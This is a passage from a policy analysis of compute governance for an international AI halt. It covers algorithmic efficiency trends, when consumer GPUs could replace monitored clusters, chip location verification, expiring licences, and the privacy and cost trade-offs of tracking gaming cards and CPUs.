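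A critic objected that the slopes for individual levels of ability ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and attributed this to two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. In their predictions for September 2026, Scher expected somebody to match a recent DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training computation, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. Nobody seems to have published the result.

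Two newer estimates are much lower. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a gain of 1.57x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x, but it is mainly about the computation needed to run models.

| Estimate | Fall per year | What it measures | Range given |
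|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3x | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | training for a given score across many benchmarks | 2x to 50x |
| Scher | 16x or 60x | catching up with an existing model | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | 10x | all training, including post-training | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | mainly running a model at a fixed score | 1.5x to 7.5x |
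| Patel and Han | 1.57x | small pre-training runs | 1.49x to 1.65x |

The 10x is Ho's personal guess, which he says could easily change. Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* also explains a weakness in most of these estimates. They are too low if the developers with the best methods tend to use the most computation, and too high if those developers tend to use less.

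The 60x rate is probably the wrong one for a Halt. It describes how quickly others catch up with an existing model, whereas MIRI wants to stop development before anyone builds a dangerous one. Secret developers could still learn from today's open models, but they would have to do the last part of the work themselves. If a dangerous model existed and people could copy its answers, the 60x rate would be more relevant.

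### From 38 cards to one

A single consumer GPU is a natural end point for the calculation. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper published in August, Barnett (2026) says that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

If a job needs N cards today and the computation it requires falls by a factor of r each year, one card will be enough after log N ÷ log r years. The table applies this to the 38 cards that equal MIRI's cluster limit and to the 1,900 cards that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

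| Fall per year | Years until one card replaces 38 | Years until one card replaces 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| 2.5x | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 3x | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 6x | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 10x | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 60x | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The first column overstates the card's training performance because it uses TPP. With the 32-bit running totals usual in training, it takes about 76 RTX 5090s to match 16 H100s, which adds seven or eight months at 3x a year and two months at 60x a year. The card would also have to run for two years to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model, which is how long the drafters expect 16 H100s to take now.

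The cluster limit would much sooner stop keeping illegal training slow. After one year of progress at 3x, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train a model that matches today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in eight months instead of two years. At 6x it would take four months, and at 60x about 12 days.

### Why a single card might take longer

Better training methods reduce computation faster than they reduce memory. A 10²⁴ FLOP run suits a model of about 90 billion parameters, and the best size shrinks only with the square root of the computation. A 38-fold fall in computation would therefore leave a model of about 15 billion parameters, which takes around 230 GB to train, more than the combined memory of seven RTX 5090s. Computation would have to fall about 2,000-fold to reach the 2-billion-parameter model that fits on one card, so the table's second column is the better guide. A developer could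 partly avoid the memory limit by training a smaller model on more text than usual, or by moving data in and out of the computer's ordinary memory, but both have drawbacks.

Small training runs also seem to benefit less from new methods. Ho's 2024 study implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing the main innovations from small models. After adding estimates from other papers, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale.

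Most of the missing gain appears to come from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, the advantage was 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs gives about 350-fold. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, since the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the runs they are meant to explain. But Patel and Han's result supports the same conclusion. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could perform in about two days.

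So the rate of progress may drop as the job shrinks towards the size one card can handle. The low figures could still be too low, because neither group tested distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. Anyone with a gaming card and a strong open-weight model could use the same method.

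Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and this uncertainty matters more than any of the corrections above. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods rather than 10²⁴, the dates in the second column would be 6.3 years later at 3x a year and 3.9 years later at 6x. If an existing open model needs only a little more training to become dangerous, the dates are far too late.

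### Faster gaming cards

Hardware improves as well, and the two trends multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5x a year over six decades, and Scher and Thiergart use 1.3x. Those are general figures, so the table shows how Nvidia's top gaming cards have changed, using nominal specifications and launch prices.

| Card | Launched | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
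|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 2,272 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,284 | 24 GB | 1,010 GB/s | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | $1,999 |

Over the whole period, TPP grew about 1.28x a year and TPP per dollar 1.2x. Nearly all the improvement per dollar came with the RTX 4090; the RTX 5090 delivers only about 1 per cent more TPP per dollar than the 4090. Memory grew only 7 per cent a year, so the memory problem will persist for some time.

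If TPP keeps growing at 1.28x a year, a top gaming card will match an H100 around the middle of 2028. MIRI's proposal to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent would then start to cover single gaming cards. With hardware growth alone, it would take almost 15 years for one card to match the 38. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, it would take 3.3 years without hardware growth and 2.7 with it. At 6x a year, it would take 2.0 years without hardware growth and 1.8 with it. Faster gaming cards are therefore a minor part of the problem unless algorithmic progress slows a great deal.

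### Lowering the limit

The obvious response is to lower the limit as the required computation falls. Scher and Thiergart say monitoring has to expand over time or start broad, and MIRI's draft lets the parties change its thresholds.

Keeping the cluster limit equally strict would be difficult because the parties would have to halve it so often: every seven or eight months at 3x a year, every four or five months at 6x, and every two months at 60x. At 6x, the United States and China would have to agree on a new halving two or three times a year.

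Each cut to the limit also affects more people. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below one H100 after two and a half years, below one RTX 5090 after 3.3 years, and below one RTX 3060 after a little over five. By then it would cover a large share of the 100 to 300 million gaming GPUs that people may own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit drops, and Barnett accepts that a lower limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive. If the worry is training spread across many small sites, he suggests first trying a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters.

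Lowering the limit on the size of training runs is easier because it adds no hardware to the list. It would keep declared data centres from training more capable models each year, but it would not stop somebody from training in secret on a few gaming cards.

### Restricting research

MIRI proposes slowing the progress itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training across scattered machines. Authorities would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Barnett thinks a halt would need some restrictions of this kind to last more than a few months.

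If restrictions cut algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year, it would take nine years, rather than two or three, before one RTX 5090 could do the work that now takes 38. A regime could then leave gaming cards off its hardware list for most of a decade.

Limits on chips might themselves slow research progress somewhat. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may not recognise an innovation that helps only at large scale unless they can run large experiments. If most progress comes from such innovations, a ban on large training runs would slow it even without controls on research.

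Enforcement is the weak point. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres. But he also argues that few people can currently advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them into a secret project.

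The ban's scope is also hard to define. Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods had improved it only 3.7-fold. Much of the data work is collecting web pages and filtering out the bad ones. A ban on new algorithms would miss this, and extending it to better data filtering would affect a lot of ordinary software work. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, but only small models fit on gaming cards.

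Controls on human researchers would achieve little if AI systems could do the research. Tadepalli modelled whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the situation a Halt would create. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, and his model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which a Halt would restrict. The result still suggests that authorities would have to watch what existing models do in data centres as well as what people publish.

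### Acting before the hardware spreads

*The Closing Window* argues that governments should prepare now, whether or not they decide on a halt. Barnett classifies the ways they could lose the option to halt by how hard each is to reverse. He rates untracked hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

His proposals include:

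- finding existing stocks of AI chips, and requiring new ones to prove their location in order to work,
- steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres,
- stopping chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections, and
- opening talks between the United States and China.

All of this is much easier for accelerators than for gaming cards, which have already spread about as widely as they could. Early action would not get those cards back, but it could keep them unimportant by starting research restrictions while a dangerous model still needs thousands of them. At 6x a year, after one more year the limit would have to be fewer than three H100s to give the protection that a limit of 16 gives now.

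Barnett acknowledges that there is no clear point of no return. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that can automate AI research. He concludes that governments should act early because a warning might come too late. A sceptic could reply that the same argument could be made every year, whatever the evidence. The argument is more convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as recording where accelerators are, than for more burdensome ones. Steering small buyers towards rented chips, for example, would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud providers.

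### Tracking as a way to buy time

A government could also limit the list to accelerators and accept that this will work only for a while. MIRI's drafters believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if it started today, but they want a halt that can last for decades and concede that new development methods could weaken it. If progress runs at 3x to 6x a year with no research restrictions, one gaming card could do the work of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in roughly four to seven years, and small groups of cards could do it sooner.

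A delay of a few years might be worth having, because safety researchers and people building better monitoring for large data centres could use the time. But tracking accelerators would delay only the training of new models. A single RTX 5090 can already run open models that trail the frontier by about a year, and tracking accelerators does not delay that.

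## Could consumer cards and CPUs be tracked or switched off, and at what cost?

Governments could probably track most new data-centre accelerators within a few years. Gaming cards would be much harder to track, because they have no supported way to prove their identity over the internet and perhaps a hundred million people own one. Switching off either kind of chip remotely would take longer to make possible, since no AI chip on sale seems to need anyone's permission to run.

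### How a chip can show where it is

Most proposals for location verification time a chip's replies to a server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version with "landmark" servers, which stand in known places and which the authority trusts. In outline:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which the owner can't read or change, and records which key belongs to which chip.
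2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is no more than 800 km from that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal go faster.

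IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged timed replies the most promising approach and estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the methods they reviewed, which included GPS, video inspections and inventory software, only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. CSET recommends timed replies, backed up by a small number of inspections.

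The method only works if the key stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU by small quirks in its hardware instead, and in small tests they correctly identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. This might one day help with cards that have no key, but someone would first have to record each card's quirks.

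A chip that stops replying to a tracking system is usually less suspicious in a home computer than in a data centre. A data-centre accelerator normally runs around the clock, so an inspector has a reason to ask why it stopped. A gaming PC is off for most of the day, and its owner may sell it, put it in a cupboard or move house.

### Licences that run out

Location verification only tells the authority where a chip is. To switch chips off, most designs rely on a licence that expires:

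1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number and the chip's identity to the authority.
2. If the owner has met the conditions, such as passing an inspection, the authority signs a licence for that chip and that number.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which may be an amount of computation or a period of time.
4. The allowance runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

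The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. To switch off a chip, the authority declines to renew its licence. It doesn't need to find the chip or send it a command, and the owner can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the internet. With 30-day licences, a dangerous project could continue for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce that delay, but if they lasted only one day, a failure at the licensing office could stop every licensed chip in the world by the next morning.

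An off-switch needs more hardware than a location check. The chip must have a protected counter, a source of random numbers, a copy of the authority's public key and circuits that can block its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors, or about 3 per cent of those in an RTX 3060, which has a much smaller chip. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

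The cheapest design adapts the performance counters already in H100s, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and according to the paper, this design is the weakest against a determined owner.

None of the three is ready. The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If the firms started now, enough chips would have the controls between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If algorithms become 3 to 6 times more efficient each year, a single RTX 5090 could have enough computing power by late 2028 to early 2030 to do work that takes 38 of them today, although its small memory would probably delay this.

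### Which cards and CPUs have the features?

CPUs are better equipped than gaming cards. The table shows what manufacturers have publicly offered.

| Hardware | Can it prove its identity remotely? | Can it refuse to work without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and B200 | yes | no |
| RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 | no supported way | no |
| Recent Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC server CPUs | yes | no, apart from a few optional functions on some Xeons |
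| Windows 11 PCs | yes, through a security chip or the CPU | no |
| Apple Macs with Apple's own processors | yes, to Apple | partly, through the anti-theft lock |

Gaming cards already check that Nvidia has signed their firmware, so Nvidia could probably build the other features into future models fairly easily. Server CPUs can prove their identity because cloud customers want evidence that the machine they are renting is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. Windows 11 requires a security module called a TPM, which can sign messages with its own key. However, a TPM can take about a tenth of a second to sign, and in that time a signal could travel 10,000 km and back. A TPM could therefore help to register a computer but would be little use for finding one.

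On-chip licences also have precedents outside AI. Intel has sold Xeons with some built-in functions switched off until the customer buys a signed licence. Apple's Activation Lock stops a thief from setting up a stolen Mac without the owner's password. But customers had something to gain from both features, and neither relies on a licence that expires every month unless a government chooses to renew it.

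Chips that people already own can't gain new circuits, but software may be enough to check the location of accelerators. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia planned to offer this feature first on its Blackwell generation and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere chips. The RTX 5090 gaming card is also called Blackwell, but its chip is different from the B200 data-centre accelerator. Owners of gaming cards could more easily avoid such an update by keeping the old driver.

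That leaves registration by the owner, a buy-back, or waiting for old cards to wear out. At $2,000 each, buying back the estimated 2 to 5 million RTX 4090- and 5090-class cards would cost $4 billion to $10 billion, which a few rich governments could afford. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and many owners would presumably refuse to sell. Buying back all 100 to 300 million gaming GPUs at an average of $300 would cost $30 billion to $90 billion, and the owners would then need replacements.

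### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has tracking software for accelerators, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as a tool for companies to monitor their own chips. It later reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Nvidia announced a much wider requirement on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that every non-US neocloud (a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips) will have to install the software. This will let Nvidia confirm the chips' identity and location during US government inspections. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The company says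 Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. It works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin can also use it to prove that their components are genuine. Nvidia has not given a deadline or explained how it will check locations during an audit.

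The software is not an off-switch. When it was first released, Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it could not disable a GPU or change how it works. Jacobs also doubted that it would do much against smuggling while installation was optional. The new requirement makes installation mandatory for one group of customers, but companies that use their own chips can still choose not to install it.

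### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account. This is one politician's recollection, and he has an interest in the bill, but it fits what Nvidia has done since. Independent experts had already told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that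 Nvidia's chips contained much of the necessary technology.

Critics argue more convincingly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. An off-switch has the same problem, since a chip can do dangerous work in the building where the authority expects it to be.

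Trade associations also want companies to test the technology globally before any law requires it. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody will deploy it globally without a law. That objection is reasonable, but Nvidia's requirement may provide the test anyway.

All of this evidence concerns data-centre chips, and some of it doesn't apply to gaming cards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they still strongly deter cheating, particularly by large projects that would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That argument is weaker for someone with forty gaming cards, who would have far fewer locations to fake.

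Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to check its licence before connecting. That would be much closer to an off-switch than anything now before Congress.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

If chips don't report their location, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly visible if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A site of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, like those on 43 per cent of American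 commercial buildings.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the two researchers say that a government determined to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

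Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about that much power.

Gaming cards' higher power use makes a very large site slightly easier to find. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 24,000 RTX 5090s, drawing nearly 14 megawatts. But the 1,900 cards that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would draw 1.1 megawatts, which could pass for a hotel's power use. A group of 38 cards, enough to exceed MIRI's limit, would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 18 American homes. If cards were spread across hundreds of homes, inspectors would have no single site to find.

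Most research on verification excludes such small sites. Heim et al. (2025), for example, study how to oversee AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips.

Accelerators are easier to trace through paperwork than by satellite. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, mostly without site visits. There is no equivalent for gaming cards, because shops usually have no reason to record who will use them.

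### Why factory checks miss gaming cards and CPUs

Inspectors could instead count chips as factories make them. For accelerators, they would check the few plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or do advanced packaging. A frontier accelerator needs both, so the amount of HBM produced limits how many accelerators anyone can build.

A gaming card needs neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor advanced packaging. Its maker solders ordinary graphics memory onto a circuit board around the processor, and many companies can package the processor. Most CPUs use memory modules that plug into the computer's main board. A few, such as Intel's Xeon Max, use HBM and would be included in a count of it.

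An authority could get reliable production totals for gaming chips and CPUs from a handful of firms. TSMC knows how many processors it makes for the RTX 40 and 50 series, and Intel knows how many CPUs it makes. Tracking is harder once the chips leave the factory, because graphics processors go to dozens of card makers, then to distributors and shops, and often to a second owner a few years later.

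These cards have proved hard to track even when their export is controlled. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through smuggling routes in Southeast Asia. The chips included GPUs based on AD102, the design used in the RTX 4090 and several professional cards.

### Privacy and the number of owners

Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware out partly to protect privacy, and even MIRI thinks that monitoring consumers' computers would be wrong. Some methods would intrude more than others. A timed reply locates a card to within a few hundred kilometres, which is less precise than the location a website can usually get from a visitor's internet address. A register of everybody who owns a powerful computer is much more sensitive, and so is any system that checks what the computer is doing. An oppressive government could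 use either to find dissidents, journalists or people who run a private AI model to keep the state from reading their questions.

The number of owners would also make enforcement difficult. If a location check wrongly flagged one card in a thousand each year, 200 million cards would produce 200,000 false alarms. Officials would have to ignore most of them or visit many people who had done nothing wrong.

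### Security and cost

If chips had a built-in disabling function, someone who stole the authority's signing key might be able to disable a large share of the world's computers, or license chips that should have stayed off. A mistake could also do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

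This risk is much greater for CPUs than for gaming cards, because a hospital with disabled servers may lose patients' records, while a gamer with a disabled card can't play for a few days. It is also greater for hundreds of millions of unattended machines than for accelerators, whose professional operators can install a new licence by hand.

Foreign buyers are already suspicious of location features. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that they could. A disabling function would give buyers a stronger reason to look for other suppliers, as CSET expected Intel's Chinese customers to do. Nvidia's gaming business alone took in about $11 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025.

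The added circuits would be a small part of the cost of an expensive card, but they could more than double the cost of a cheap chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* gives the example of a $2 controller chip that would cost $5 with location tracking, before counting the extra power and software. Governing AI doesn't require tracking such chips, but a list that covered everything with a processor could raise their cost by similar amounts.

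### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other US states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar protections.

These laws would not block a national regime, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. They could stop a state from passing its own rules, or make its officials less willing to help. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but a register of every gaming card would have trouble passing the narrow-tailoring test, because nearly everyone on it would be playing games. A limit on clusters would be more likely to pass.

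### Limiting how many cards can work together

Regulators could leave gamers alone if gaming cards were hard to combine in large numbers. When the US government tightened its chip controls in 2023, it asked for technical ways to stop people linking many chips to train powerful models, so that it could exempt some chips from the controls. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, responded in 2024 with a study of two mechanisms, the expiring licence and what they called a "fixed set". A fixed set would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. Connections outside the group would be far too slow for ordinary large-scale training.

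A gaming card with such a limit could stay off an export list without becoming a cheap substitute for an accelerator. The idea also works for data-centre chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that would verify how a cluster is put together and cap the number of accelerators in it.

A linking limit wouldn't require owners to register or contact anyone, and most gamers would never notice it because they use one card. But it has two serious weaknesses. It does nothing about a model that fits on one card, and low-bandwidth training methods make it less useful against training too. Covenant-72B's participants used links no faster than 500 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home networks. A cap low enough to stop that kind of training could also interfere with game downloads.

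Nvidia has tried to restrict its gaming cards before, without lasting success. In 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying cards faster than gamers could, it released the RTX 3060 with a feature that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. It later added the limit to new versions of several other cards, and it sold separate products to miners.

AI would be harder to single out than mining was. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern of memory use, whereas AI models vary widely and change every few months. Modern games also run small AI models, such as ones that sharpen the picture. But Nvidia limited mining only to manage a shortage, and it could probably build a stronger limit into the hardware if a law required one. A cap on connections wouldn't require detecting what the card is calculating.

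### Reporting bulk sales, or regulating only clusters

Governments could also require sellers to report large orders. If the threshold were 20 top-end cards in a year, the records would include anyone who bought 1,900 cards from a few distributors, but almost no gamers. Companies that rent out gaming cards could report in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates identity checks on cloud customers as achievable in the near term, but notes that a customer can split the work between several providers. Buyers can split their orders too, so the reports would have to go to one office that could add them up. Most second-hand sales would still go unreported.

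The least burdensome rule covers only clusters, as the main limit in MIRI's draft does. The table compares these options with a full registry.

| Option | New hardware needed? | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every gaming card | no, but checks would need it | every owner | too many people, and cards already sold |
| Report bulk sales | no | sellers, and firms that rent out cards | split orders and second-hand sales |
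| Limit linking | yes | chip makers | old cards, single-card models and low-bandwidth training |
| Regulate only clusters | no | people who assemble many cards | small clusters are hard to find |

A cluster rule would be cheap, and governments could adopt it without waiting for new chips. It only works if somebody notices the cluster, and 38 cards in a back room are easy to miss. Reports of bulk sales would provide some leads. Whistleblowers would provide others, since a project of any size needs staff. Inspectors would then have to follow up the leads in person. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and warns that people can stage or fake video tours. Inspectors could therefore handle a few hundred suspicious orders a year, but not a few million gaming PCs.
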